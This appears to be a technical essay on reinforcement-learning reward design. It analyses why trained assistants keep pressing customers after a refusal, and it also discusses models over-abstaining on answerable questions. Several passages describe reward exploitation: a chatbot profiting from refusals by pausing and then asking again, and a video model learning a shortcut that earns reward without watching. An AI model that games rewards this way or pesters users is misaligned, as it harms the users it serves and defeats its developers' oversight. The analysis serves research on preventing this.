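Testing a model before and after reward training gives some evidence of the reward's effect, but the training also exposes the model to new tasks and conversations. A cleaner test would train two copies of the model on the same conversations about train bookings and insurance, for the same number of steps. One copy would be rewarded for selling the policy, and the other for booking the right train, whatever the customer said about insurance. If the first copy then repeated its offers more often than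 the second, the reward would be the likely cause.

Causes can also multiply each other's effects, so researchers should vary them together. In an invented example of the refund task, a model before reward training sends 2 further messages after a refusal under a plain instruction and 6 under "keep trying anything". After training, it sends 3 and 20. Training therefore adds 1 message under the plain instruction and 14 under the forceful one. A researcher who tested only one instruction would miss that training mainly changed how strongly the model reacts to being told to persist.

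A similar design would suit Search-R1, with four versions of the training that vary whether the search tool sometimes refuses and whether answering "unknown" earns a reward when the index lacks the answer. If meeting refusals in training taught the model to stop even when "unknown" earned nothing, unfamiliarity with refusals would better explain its persistence. If the model learned to stop only when "unknown" earned a reward, the reward would be the better explanation.

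All of these comparisons need repeated runs, but the refund simulation had one run per model. If one version of an agent tries again in 10% of conversations and another in 30%, researchers need about 60 conversations with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

Outsiders can run only some of these tests. A company that uses Grok Bot can now turn off the check-ins and see whether its gateway still records unprompted requests. It can't easily test the underlying model because, Forkast reports, the platform automatically picks the model for each bot, and users can't choose it or keep it from changing. To find out whether a woken bot would respect the previous day's refusals, xAI would have to run the same check-in with and without those refusals in the model's input, using versions of the model from before and after reward training.

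## Whether another attempt pays: flat, graded and one-time penalties

Training two copies of an assistant with different rewards would show whether the reward causes persistence, and simple arithmetic can predict the result. Suppose a customer has declined travel insurance, and the assistant can drop the subject or ask again. The reward is 2 for a sale and 0 for stopping. Each further attempt has a 0.4 chance of success, and there is no limit on the number of attempts. A policy that maximises its average reward will ask again whenever asking has a higher expected reward than stopping. Real training only approaches such a policy, but the calculation shows whether a penalty encourages or discourages further attempts.

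### Three ways to charge for a rejection

A flat penalty takes off 1 each time the customer says no again. One more attempt then earns 2 with probability 0.4 and loses 1 with probability 0.6, for an average of 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which beats stopping. If the customer refuses, the assistant faces the same choice as before, because stopping would not refund the penalty. So it asks again, and goes on asking until the customer agrees. If $W$ is the value of carrying on like this, then

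$$W = 0.4 \times 2 + 0.6\,(-1 + W)$$

which gives $W = 0.5$. On average the customer refuses another 1.5 times before agreeing, and those refusals cost 1.5 of the 2 that the sale pays.

More generally, if a yes pays $V$, a rejection costs $c$ and an attempt succeeds with probability $p$, one more attempt is worth making when

$$pV > (1-p)\,c$$

In the example, the two sides are equal when the penalty is about 1.33. With a flat penalty of 1.3, the assistant would keep asking until it got a yes, while with 1.4 it would stop at once. The penalty needed to stop it depends heavily on the odds of a yes. In the earlier insurance example, where a sale earned a reward of 1 and one customer in eight gave in, any penalty above 1/7 would be enough.

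A graded penalty can stop the assistant even if it starts low. Suppose the first new rejection carries a penalty of 1, the second 2 and the third 3. The first further attempt is still worth 0.2, but the second is worth 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4 and the third −1.0, so the assistant asks once more and then stops.

A one-time penalty, by contrast, stops deterring attempts once it has been applied. If the first new rejection carries a penalty of 1 and later ones carry none, the assistant can then keep asking without penalty until the customer agrees, which is worth the full 2. Even with the first penalty included, asking again is worth 0.8 + 0.6 × (−1 + 2) = 1.4. A one-time penalty above 3.33 would deter the first further attempt, but if the assistant makes that attempt anyway, the penalty won't deter the next one, however large it is. Dynalize, the method with the changing list of penalties, penalized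 each flaw once per rollout in its multi-turn training, so repeating a flaw within the same conversation added no further penalty.

In these figures, the developer penalizes only failed attempts, so pestering carries no penalty when it works. If every further attempt is penalized by 1, including one that makes the sale, another attempt is worth 0.8 − 1 = −0.2 and the assistant stops immediately.

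A reward for stopping can also make it better to stop than to ask again. Suppose the flat penalty of 1 applies and the assistant earns $s$ whenever it accepts a refusal and ends the attempt. Asking once more, then stopping if the customer refuses, is worth 0.2 + 0.6$s$, while stopping at once is worth $s$. Stopping at once is therefore best when $s$ is above 0.5.

| Charge for each new rejection | Value of asking again | Best policy at constant odds | Best policy if the odds halve after each no |
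|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | Never stops | Never stops |
| Flat, 1 | 0.5 | Never stops | Stops after one attempt |
| Flat, 1.5 | Below 0 | Stops at once | Stops at once |
| Graded: 1, 2, 3 and so on | 0.2 | Stops after one attempt | Stops after one attempt |
| One-time, 1 | 1.4 | Never stops | Never stops |
| Flat, 1, with a stopping reward of 0.6 | 0.56, against 0.6 for stopping | Stops at once | Stops at once |

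### Changing odds and capped penalties

Constant odds are unrealistic, since someone who has said no four times is probably less likely to say yes than someone who has said it once. A flat penalty works better when the odds fall. Rearranging the inequality above, another attempt pays only if

$$p > \frac{c}{V + c}$$

which is one third when a sale pays 2 and a rejection costs 1. If the chance of success halves after each no, from 0.4 to 0.2 to 0.1, the second attempt already falls below one third and the assistant stops after the first. If the chance drops by only a tenth each time, it stays above one third for two attempts. Under a one-time penalty, falling odds don't help, because a free attempt is worth making at any chance above zero.

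The chance that another attempt succeeds can fall after a refusal even when no customer changes their mind. Suppose half of customers agree 80% of the time and the other half never do, so the first attempt succeeds 40% of the time. Most customers who refuse it belong to the second group, so the next attempt has only about a 13% chance of succeeding. A policy that can't tell the groups apart therefore stops after one attempt, but one that can tell them apart never asks the second group and keeps asking the first until they agree. A flat penalty of 1 would then protect only the customers who would never have bought.

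The chance of success can also rise, as when a simulated user holds out at first and gives in later. Suppose the next attempt has a 0.2 chance of success, the one after it 0.6, and any later attempt none. The next attempt is worth −0.4 on its own, so an assistant that looked only one attempt ahead would stop. But if that attempt fails, the assistant can make a second one worth 0.8. The two together are worth 0.24, so it is willing to make both.

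Developers may want to cap a graded penalty so that one bad conversation doesn't dominate training. If the cap applies to each rejection, it has to stay above the break-even point of 1.33. With a cap of 2, the assistant still stops after one attempt. With a cap of 1.2, every attempt has a small positive expected reward, so the assistant never stops.

A cap on the total penalty is riskier, because further attempts add no penalty once the total reaches the cap. With a total cap of 3, the assistant reaches the cap at its second rejection. Continuing until the customer agrees is then worth 0.68, so the assistant does that. With a total cap of 6, the assistant again stops after one attempt, but if it happened to make two failed attempts anyway, it would gain by continuing.

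Limiting the number of attempts does not change the assistant's incentive to make each one. Under the flat penalty of 1, each attempt is worth 0.2 by itself, so the assistant would use every attempt available.

### A chatbot rewarded for pausing

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Proactive Information Probing*, trained a customer-service chatbot with a reward that combines a flat penalty with a reward for backing off. The chatbot answers customers' questions while trying to collect business information from them. For example, someone who asks about the price of iron ore might get a question about inventory levels in return. On each turn, a small model with 0.6 billion parameters decides whether to ask or only to answer, and a larger language model writes the reply. The researchers trained only the small model, with these rewards:

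| What the chatbot does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Asks, and gets the information | +2.0 |
| Asks, and the user refuses | −1.0 |
| Asks, and the user neither answers nor refuses | −0.2 |
| Pauses straight after a refusal | +1.5 |
| Pauses straight after an ignored question | +0.3 |
| Pauses for a second turn in a row | −2.0 |
| Anything else | 0 |

If the conversation had only one turn left after a refusal, asking again would be worth 2$p$ − (1 − $p$), or 3$p$ − 1, where $p$ is the chance of success. Pausing would be worth 1.5. Asking would therefore be the better choice only if $p$ exceeded 5/6, which seems to protect the user strongly.

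But a conversation can last eight turns, and a pause doesn't end the attempt. With two turns left, the chatbot could pause and then ask, which is worth 1.5 + (3$p$ − 1), or 3$p$ + 0.5. Or it could ask immediately and pause if the user refuses, which is worth 1.5$p$ + 0.5. Pausing first is better at any chance of success above zero. (Rewards shrink by 1% per turn, which hardly affects the comparison.) The pause only delays the next question by one turn, because staying quiet after it loses 2.0, while even a question with no chance of success loses only 1.0.

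Under the policy that maximises this reward, the assistant therefore asks, pauses for one turn after a refusal and asks again. With a user who refuses every time, it loses 4.0 for four questions and gains 6.0 for four pauses. Its total over the eight turns is 2.0 before the small discount, the same as it gets with a user who answers the first question.

The chatbot can gain from refusals because the reward for pausing is larger than the penalty for the refusal before it. A booking assistant could do the same if its developer gave it a reward of 0.6 for dropping each declined offer and no penalty for making the offer. It could offer luggage cover and then a seat upgrade, and receive 0.6 each time the customer declined and it dropped the offer. The developer would remove this gain by making the penalty for a declined offer at least as large as the reward for dropping it.

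The trained chatbot did not follow the reward-maximising policy exactly. In one sample conversation, the user declined to discuss a firm's commercial mortgages. The chatbot answered the user's own questions for two turns, then asked again and got the figures. The second turn without asking should have incurred a penalty of 2.0. In another conversation, the chatbot asked about tax deductions, was refused and immediately repeated the question. After the second refusal, it did not ask again in the remaining six turns. By the published values, five of those turns each incurred a penalty of 2.0, twice the penalty for another refused question.

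Its earlier training may explain this restraint. Before using any rewards, Huang and colleagues taught the small model to imitate 600 synthetic conversations, in which one of the rules was to answer without asking when a user explicitly refuses. Reward training then lasted only 500 conversations. The researchers also tested the model without each stage, using simulated users. The results below are averages over two collections of financial questions, with two different language models writing the replies:

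| Training of the small model | Got the information, GPT-4o mini | Questions rejected, GPT-4o mini | Got the information, Qwen3 8B | Questions rejected, Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.3% | 14.4% | 60.1% | 37.3% |
| Reward only | 86.9% | 42.2% | 75.2% | 52.0% |
| Both | 87.4% | 24.6% | 74.1% | 36.7% |

Adding reward training to imitation made the chatbot more successful in every case. With GPT-4o mini it also raised the share of questions that users rejected, while with Qwen3 8B that share hardly changed. Reward training alone produced the most rejections with both models. This fits the arithmetic, but the rejection rate doesn't show how many questions came after an earlier refusal, because users also reject badly timed first questions.

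The full system still compared well with a chatbot that was prompted to choose when to ask. With GPT-4o mini, the prompted version got the information in 85.8% of conversations, and users rejected half of its questions. So the reward need not make a chatbot more annoying than prompting would. With the newer GPT-5.2 writing the replies, the trained system succeeded 92% of the time but answered only 76% of the users' own questions. The prompted version answered 92% of them.

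The reported gains in "overall user satisfaction" are weak evidence of how users felt about being asked again. The researchers calculated that score from the rejection rate and a rating of how smoothly each question fitted the conversation. Their trials with people had only six participants. In a review of the 100 lowest-scoring conversations, repeated questioning after an explicit refusal accounted for 17% of the failures.

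The simulated users' wording also makes it hard to judge the second attempts. Their standard refusal was "I do not want to answer right now." This refuses only for the moment, so waiting before asking again is arguably legitimate. A chatbot trained on this wording might also wait and ask again after a flat "I won't tell you that", where waiting changes nothing. Huang and colleagues did not test other wordings.

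### Charging for wrong answers

Huang and colleagues used one set of rewards throughout, so their results can't show how behaviour changes with the size of a penalty. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, did vary the size, for a related decision: whether a model should answer a question or say "I don't know". Their method, Reinforced Hesitation, pays +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, answering is worth

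$$p - \lambda(1-p) = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$$

Abstaining is worth 0, so the model should answer only when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

This is the same threshold as for another sales attempt, with $V$ equal to 1 and $c$ equal to λ. When λ is 1, the model should answer if it is more likely to be right than wrong. When λ is 10, it should be at least 91% sure.

Ordinary outcome training corresponds to λ = 0, where any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B as a search agent with the Search-R1 recipe, which gives no reward for answering "unknown", and tested it on questions whose evidence had been deleted from the index. Within 100 training steps, abstention on those questions fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% in three runs.

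Mohamadi and colleagues trained separate copies of a model at each value of λ. Copies of Qwen3.5-4B solved the harder problems in MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and copies of the smaller Qwen3-1.7B answered multiple-choice medical questions from MedMCQA.

| λ | Confidence needed to answer | Abstained, MATH | Wrong, MATH | Accuracy when answering, MATH | Abstained, MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
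| 0 | 0% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% | 0.02% |
| 1 | 50% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% | 46.2% |
| 2 | 67% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% | 78.9% |
| 5 | 83% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% | 92.8% |
| 10 | 91% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% | 99.6% |

Abstention rose with the penalty in both subjects, but by very different amounts. The mathematics model was right on most problems even without a penalty, so a threshold of 50% ruled out few of them, whereas the medical model was right only half the time. A penalty that barely affects one task can make a model abstain on almost every question in another. A penalty's effect on persistence would vary in the same way if some customers were much easier to persuade than others.

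The models tended to abstain on problems they were more likely to get wrong. On the mathematics problems that the λ = 1 copy mostly declined, the λ = 0 copy was right only 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. The λ = 1 copy might still have got about a third of the problems it declined right. Declining problems the model could have solved is the counterpart of false stopping, and it grew with the penalty. On the problems that the λ = 10 copy declined, the λ = 0 copy was right 75% of the time.

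Training can also overshoot the threshold. In a third set of experiments, on logic puzzles, the copy trained with λ = 20 learned to abstain on everything. The formula doesn't justify this, because the λ = 10 copy still averaged 0.56 per puzzle when the researchers scored it with a penalty of 20, while a model that never answers gets 0. About 80 steps into training, the λ = 10 copy was itself abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles, but by step 300 that had fallen to 10%.

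Rewarding abstention has a similar effect to penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention $r$, the model should answer when its probability $p$ of being correct is greater than $r$. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, tested this on search agents built on a version of Qwen2.5-7B. As $r$ rose from 0 to 0.8, agents that had first learned to search by imitating examples from a stronger model went from abstaining on 1.2% of questions to 44.1%. The share of their answers that were correct rose from 56% to 75%, but the share of all questions they answered correctly fell from 55% to 43%. This supports the view that Search-R1 rarely gave up because it was never rewarded for doing so.

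By contrast, agents that started reward training without those examples abstained on 99.9% of questions when abstaining earned a reward of only 0.05. By the formula, they should still have answered whenever they had more than a 5% chance of being right, and without that reward they learned to get 49% right. They probably abstained so often because they were seldom right early in training, when abstaining was easier and earned reward more reliably, and they stopped searching before they could improve. Similarly, a booking assistant that learned to stop before it learned which refusals leave another option open might never offer the cheaper policy that a customer had asked for.

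Stating the penalty in the prompt had much less effect than training with it. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models from 2024 and 2025 that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for abstaining. The models almost never abstained on school mathematics, and never did on one set of medical questions. On graduate-level science, however, GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% to 21%. The researchers also trained a single model on several penalties, stating in each prompt which one applied. Its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points across the penalties, compared with 34 for the separately trained copies. An assistant may therefore respond weakly to an instruction that states a penalty for repeated offers, even though a plain prohibition worked well in Lim and Neo's file-permission test.

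### Where the comparison with persistence fails

Confidence is a good reason to answer a question, because a calibrated model that is confident is probably right and the user wants the answer. A customer's likelihood of giving in is a much worse reason to ask again, because a threshold such as $c/(V+c)$ lets the assistant press anyone likely enough to give in, including people who do so only because they are tired or find it hard to say no. Raising the penalty protects more of these people, but it protects those most likely to give in last.

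Zhang and colleagues' solution could go wrong if applied to refusals. Instead of a fixed reward for abstaining, they gave a larger one on questions the model seldom got right and a smaller one on questions it usually got right. Their best version answered 53% of questions correctly and abstained on 19%, an improvement on the fixed reward of 0.2, which gave 49% and 24%. The rule is sensible for search, but with refusals it would reward an assistant most for leaving alone customers who would never buy, and least for respecting a no from someone who might give way.

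In Reinforced Hesitation, the model also chooses only once, either answering or saying "I don't know", so the paper can show how the size of a penalty matters but not whether it should be flat, graded or one-time. Testing that would require conversations in which the same person can refuse several times, with copies of one model trained under each kind of penalty.

A model that has learned to abstain can still answer if it is asked again. When the λ = 1 copy said "I don't know" to a logic puzzle, Mohamadi and colleagues gave it the same puzzle again, up to 64 times in all, and accepted the first answer it offered. Abstention fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and correct answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Retrying is useful for puzzles, but software that restarts an agent each time it stops could override a learned habit of accepting refusals in the same way, since the agent would bother the user again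 if it persisted in just one of many attempts.

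## How penalties become training updates

Training samples a few rollouts, compares their rewards and makes the better ones more probable, without calculating which policy would earn the most over repeated offers. A penalty can therefore change the policy only if it lowers the reward of some sampled rollouts more than others. If the assistant asks again in every sampled rollout, training may not make stopping more likely, even if the penalty is large enough that stopping would earn more.

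### Three groups of four rollouts

GRPO, the method that trained the prosecutor, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on teaching language models mathematics. In the version that Baldo and colleagues used, the advantage of rollout $i$ in a group of $G$ is its reward minus the group's average:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

The further an advantage is from zero, the more strongly the update raises or lowers the probability of that rollout.

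Suppose four rollouts continue a conversation in which a customer has just declined insurance. No further offer succeeds, and only the penalty affects the reward.

| Further offers in the four rollouts | Penalty | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Flat, 1 | −1, −1, −1, −1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1, 1 | Flat, 1 | 0, −1, −1, −1 | +0.75, −0.25, −0.25, −0.25 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | Graded, total of 1 to 4 | −1, −2, −3, −4 | +1.5, +0.5, −0.5, −1.5 |

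The assistant learns nothing from the first group because all four rollouts have the same reward, and they would still have the same reward if the penalty were 100. In the second group, one rollout happened to stop, so the update makes stopping more likely.

The third group does produce a signal, but the rollout it reinforces most is one that ignored a refusal. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that advantages within a group always add up to zero, so whenever rewards differ, the update reinforces the least bad rollout. That rollout did stop after the second refusal, which is worth reinforcing. But if training continues until every rollout makes exactly one further offer, the penalties are all equal, as in the first group, and no longer produce a signal. A graded penalty could therefore reduce an assistant's further offers from four to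 one without eliminating the last.

The training signal in the third group comes from differences between the rollouts' totals, so a flat penalty of 1 for every offer would produce the same advantages. A penalty of 1 for the first offer, 2 for the second and so on would produce advantages of +4, +2, −1 and −5. Under a one-time penalty, all four rollouts would lose 1 and every advantage would be zero, even though one rollout made four times as many offers as another.

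Groups without a signal are common. For rewards with only two possible values, Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, give the chance that a whole group agrees as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance that a single rollout earns the higher reward. If an assistant stops at once in 1% of its rollouts, 96% of groups of four contain no difference, and so do 85% of groups of 16. For a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be all right or all wrong.

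These zero-advantage groups also dilute the update from the other groups. *Selective Rollout* (2026) reports that about 40% of the rollouts in its training batches had zero advantage when agents were trained on simulated household tasks. The update averages over the whole batch, so if half the rollouts have zero advantage, the update is half as large. Some training methods discard these groups, which removes the dilution but doesn't provide examples of stopping if the policy never produced any.

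### When a helpfulness score varies too

Most rewards include more than a penalty. If a reward model also scores each rollout, the rewards in the first group will differ a little, and the update will no longer be zero. The penalty still cancels out because all four rollouts lose the same amount, so the update depends only on the reward model's scores. Training would then favour whichever renewed offer the reward model scored highest.

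The helpfulness score can also outweigh the penalty even when one rollout stops. In the next example, the rollout that stops has an average score, and the three that ask again have one high, one average and one low score. The last column divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which measures their spread.

| Rollout | Helpfulness | Penalty | Reward | Advantage | Advantage after division |
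|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 2 | 0 | 2 | +0.75 | +0.51 |
| Asks again | 4 | −1 | 3 | +1.75 | +1.18 |
| Asks again | 2 | −1 | 1 | −0.25 | −0.17 |
| Asks again | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2.25 | −1.52 |

The update reinforces one of the persistent rollouts more than twice as strongly as the one that stopped. But the three persistent rollouts still have an average advantage of −0.25, the same as if helpfulness had been constant. Over many groups, a helpfulness score unrelated to persistence makes the signal noisier but doesn't reverse it. The signal reverses only if asking again raises the helpfulness score by more than the penalty subtracts.

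### Dividing by the standard deviation

The original GRPO formula includes the division in the last column:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ its standard deviation. When rewards in a group differ only because of the penalty, dividing by $\sigma$ cancels the penalty's size. In the group where one rollout stops and three ask once more, $\sigma$ is 0.43 and the advantages are +1.73 and −0.58. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 makes both $\sigma$ and each reward's difference from $\mu$ ten times larger, so the advantages stay the same.

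When helpfulness varies too, $\sigma$ rises to 1.48 and the advantage for stopping falls from 1.73 to 0.51. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the parts of a reward are unrelated, each part's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the total reward. In the example, these correlations are 0.29 for the penalty and 0.96 for helpfulness.

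If a penalty of size $\lambda$ applies to every rollout that asks again, and a share $q$ of rollouts do, the penalty's standard deviation across rollouts is $\lambda\sqrt{q(1-q)}$. This is $0.5\lambda$ when half of the rollouts ask again, but about $0.22\lambda$ when 95% do. The penalty therefore has less influence on the comparison between rollouts when nearly all of them ask again, which is when a developer needs it most.

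Ichihara and colleagues saw the more variable part of a reward dominate training when they taught small models to translate English into Japanese. One score measured accuracy and another measured how easy the Japanese was to read. Under standard GRPO, a version of Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English instead. A judge model preferred its translations to the untrained model's only 36% of the time. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation raised this to 43%, and dividing each score by its own standard deviation before adding them raised it to 69%. Leaving out the division helped, but a part of the reward with a much wider spread can still dominate.

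Separate scaling also gives each penalty roughly the influence the developer intended. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a driving model with penalties whose weights rose automatically whenever it broke a rule too often. One rule was to stay within the drivable area in 99% of scenes. When the researchers added the rewards and penalties together before scaling them, the weight on this rule climbed almost to its maximum, but the model missed the target in training and kept improving its progress along the route instead. With separate scaling, it responded within about 1,000 steps. On real test scenes, the separately scaled model stayed within the area 92.8% of the time, compared with 88.7% for the other, although it made less progress along the route.

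The distortion can also strengthen a penalty. In a simple grid game, the same team found that adding the penalties to the reward before dividing suppressed rule-breaking almost completely, even though the penalty weights stayed small. A developer who divides the combined reward therefore can't tell from the weight alone how strong a penalty will be.

Division does have one benefit for an assistant that rarely stops. If one rollout in 16 stops, its advantage after division is +3.87, compared with +1 in an evenly split group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, treat division as a source of bias because it gives extra weight to prompts where the rollouts nearly all agree, and they recommend leaving it out. In Bay and Yearick's analysis, a group with one stop in 16 has 48% as much influence on the policy as an evenly split group if the formula divides by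 $\sigma$, but only 23% if it doesn't (assuming that the rollouts differ equally in other respects). In their simulation, the version with division improved on the hardest prompts, while the version without it stalled on them.

However, the extra weight applies to a single rollout. If the judge mislabels that rollout, for instance by missing a polite renewed offer, the update strongly reinforces the behaviour the penalty was meant to discourage.

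### When the policy never tries stopping

Neither version of the formula helps if stopping never appears among the rollouts. Liu and colleagues make the same point about mathematics, where a model that never samples a correct solution gets no signal to learn one from. Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, tried to solve this problem for models that carry on with puzzles they can't do, which they call "futile reasoning". Nobody refuses the model anything in these puzzles, so the study is about learning to give up rather than persistence after a refusal.

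Their main puzzle, Countdown, requires combining a set of numbers arithmetically to reach a target. In the first tests, five models almost never gave up unless invited to. Inviting them eliminated less than 20% of the futile attempts on the hardest puzzles. The researchers then trained two Qwen3 models using GRPO with groups of 16 responses and a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for giving up and −1 for a wrong answer.

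They expected this reward alone to fail, because the policy would seldom give up and so would seldom learn that giving up was better than being wrong. So they turned failures into examples of giving up. For each wrong rollout, they kept the reasoning up to the final answer, inserted an apology for not solving the problem, and had the model summarise how far it had got. They gave this new rollout a reward of 0 and added it to the batch alongside the original.

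If all four rollouts in a group are wrong, they all score −1 and every advantage is zero. With the four rewritten versions included, the average becomes −0.5, so before any division each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5 and each example of giving up has +0.5. In general, a group with $c$ correct and $w$ wrong answers gives each added example an advantage of

$$\frac{w - c}{c + 2w}$$

The added example's advantage is positive only if wrong answers outnumber correct ones. With three correct answers and one wrong one, its advantage is −0.4, so training discourages giving up on puzzles that the model usually solves. Mohamadi and colleagues' formula gives the same threshold of one half for a penalty of 1.

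Guan and colleagues compared the full method with simpler kinds of training. They counted as futile any failure in which the model did not give up:

| Training | Solved, 8B model | Gave up, 8B | Futile share of failures, 8B | Solved, 14B model | Gave up, 14B | Futile share of failures, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 13.9% | 65.5% | 63.3% | 7.9% | 78.6% |
| −1 for giving up | 64.1% | 0.3% | 99% | 56.4% | 2.2% | 95% |
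| 0 for giving up | 62.7% | 0.5% | 99% | 68.2% | 24.6% | 23% |
| 0 for giving up, with added examples | 61.0% | 37.2% | 7% | 67.3% | 32.5% | 1% |

For the smaller model, the reward alone had no effect, and nearly all the change came from the added examples. Even with a higher reward of 0.5 for giving up, that model still gave up on only 0.6% of puzzles. The larger model learned a good deal from the reward alone, though less than with the examples.

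These results don't quite fit the explanation that the models never gave up. The researchers say that untrained models had a 0% rate of giving up, but the table shows 13.9% for the smaller model and 7.9% for the larger one before training. If those rates were the same for every puzzle, about 91% of the smaller model's groups and 73% of the larger model's would have included at least one rollout that gave up. The larger model also learned more from the reward, even though it gave up less often to begin with. Perhaps the smaller model learned not to give up on puzzles it could usually solve, where giving up scores below average, and carried this over to the hard ones, but the study did not test this. Whatever the reason, comparing the last two rows shows that the added examples worked.

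The habit partly carried over to Sudoku, which was not part of this training. The smaller model's futile share fell from 89% to 43% while it solved almost as many puzzles as before, but the larger model's solve rate fell from 51% to 45%. A version of the smaller model trained without rewards, by imitating correct solutions and appropriate decisions to give up, gave up on 95% of the Sudoku puzzles and solved none.

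A developer could build similar examples by taking conversations in which an assistant ignored a refusal, cutting each one off just before the renewed offer, and having the model accept the refusal instead. The rewards would need more thought than they do for puzzles. If a sale earned +1, an accepted refusal 0 and a failed offer −1, the formula above would favour accepting the refusal only with customers who refuse more often than they agree when asked again.

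### Which reply ignored the no

Even when the rollouts differ in the right way, a single score for a whole conversation doesn't show which reply was at fault. In their multi-turn training, Baldo and colleagues calculated one advantage for each conversation and applied it to every token in the policy's replies. Suppose an assistant finds the train, offers insurance again after the user has refused it, books the right seat and confirms the departure time. If the repeated offer brings the conversation's score below average, the update makes all four replies less likely, including the correct booking.

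Comparing rollouts corrects some of this. Suppose all four rollouts in the second group book the right seat. One has an advantage of +0.75 and the other three have −0.25, so the advantages for the booking sum to zero. The renewed offer appears only in the three rollouts with −0.25, so its advantages sum to −0.75. Roughly speaking, the update discourages the offer without discouraging the booking.

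This works only for replies that are equally common with and without the offer, but conversations tend to diverge after a refusal. For example, a simulated customer may complain about being asked again, and the assistant may apologise. The apology then occurs only in penalised rollouts, so training discourages the apology along with the offer.

The penalty can also affect what the assistant learns to do before a refusal. If rollouts begin before the first offer, an assistant that never mentions insurance can't be refused, so it is never penalized. The update may then discourage first offers, which are legitimate, and the assistant might stop suggesting things customers would have wanted. Starting every rollout just after a refusal avoids this, because the first offer is then part of the prompt and the update affects only what the policy writes next.

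Longer conversations can dilute the penalty too. Liu and colleagues note that standard GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its length, which weakens the correction for every token of a long, bad answer. If two rollouts have the same advantage of −0.25, each token in a 400-token rollout receives a quarter of the correction that each token in a 100-token rollout does. Asking again makes a conversation longer, so under a one-time penalty the most persistent rollouts could receive the weakest correction per token. Their version of GRPO removes this division as well.

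Scoring each step separately limits which replies a penalty affects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an earlier version of Lambert's textbook, describes a form of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the scaled rewards that come after it. If each reply gets its reward when it ends, and only the second of four replies ignored the refusal, the penalty affects the first two replies but not the last two, the booking and the confirmation. Baldo and colleagues' judge already checked each reply individually, so it had identified the replies at fault before the reward combined the results into one number.

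## When penalties start and how consistently they apply

The same penalty can have different effects early and late in training because the sampled replies change as the policy changes. In the earlier calculation for the insurance offer, training against a reward model raised the share of renewed offers from 10% to as much as 98%. At 10%, about 81% of groups of 16 rollouts contain both an assistant that stops and one that asks again, so a penalty can distinguish them. Only 28% of groups contain both at 98%, so a developer who waits for the habit to become obvious has fewer examples of stopping to reinforce.

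No published experiment seems to have varied when a penalty for ignoring refusals starts. The closest experiment involves a model that processes videos.

### The same penalty, early and late

In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct to answer questions about videos. The model received a reward of 0.9 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for the right format. A model can earn this reward without following the events in the video, by guessing from the wording of the question or from single frames. Xu calls this a visual shortcut.

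Xu measured it with 640 multiple-choice questions about the order of events, none of them from the training data. The model answered each question twice, once with the original video and once with its frames shuffled. The score is the share of answers that stayed the same. With five options, a model that guessed at random on the shuffled video would score about 0.2, while a model that ignored the order of events would score close to 1.

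Without a penalty, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.78 for the first 16 steps. It then rose to about 0.91 by step 24 and levelled off. A second run with a different random seed followed almost the same curve. The change took about eight steps, so a developer who checked the model every 50 steps would have found that it had already learned the shortcut.

Xu then subtracted a penalty from the reward for every answer that was correct but stayed the same when the frames were shuffled. The table shows the results once each run had levelled off. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

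| Penalty weight | Score (answers unchanged) | Correct | Correct and unchanged | Correct and changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

A heavier penalty lowered the score by a similar amount at each step. Xu interprets the fall in accuracy as the loss of correct answers that the model hadn't based on watching. But the share of correct answers that depended on the order of events rose by only 13 percentage points, while the share of wrong answers rose by 27. The reward may have encouraged this, because at a weight of 1, a correct but unchanged answer earned 0 and a wrong answer in the right format earned 0.1. A penalty for renewed offers could also lower the persistence rate by making an assistant worse at its job, which is a reason to measure false stopping as well.

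For the timing test, Xu took three saved copies of the model from the run without a penalty and trained each for another 50 steps with a weight of 1:

- In the copy from before the shortcut formed, the score fell to 0.60.
- In the copy from the middle of the rise, it fell only to about 0.74 to 0.78.
- In the copy from after the shortcut had settled, it stayed between 0.78 and 0.88 throughout.

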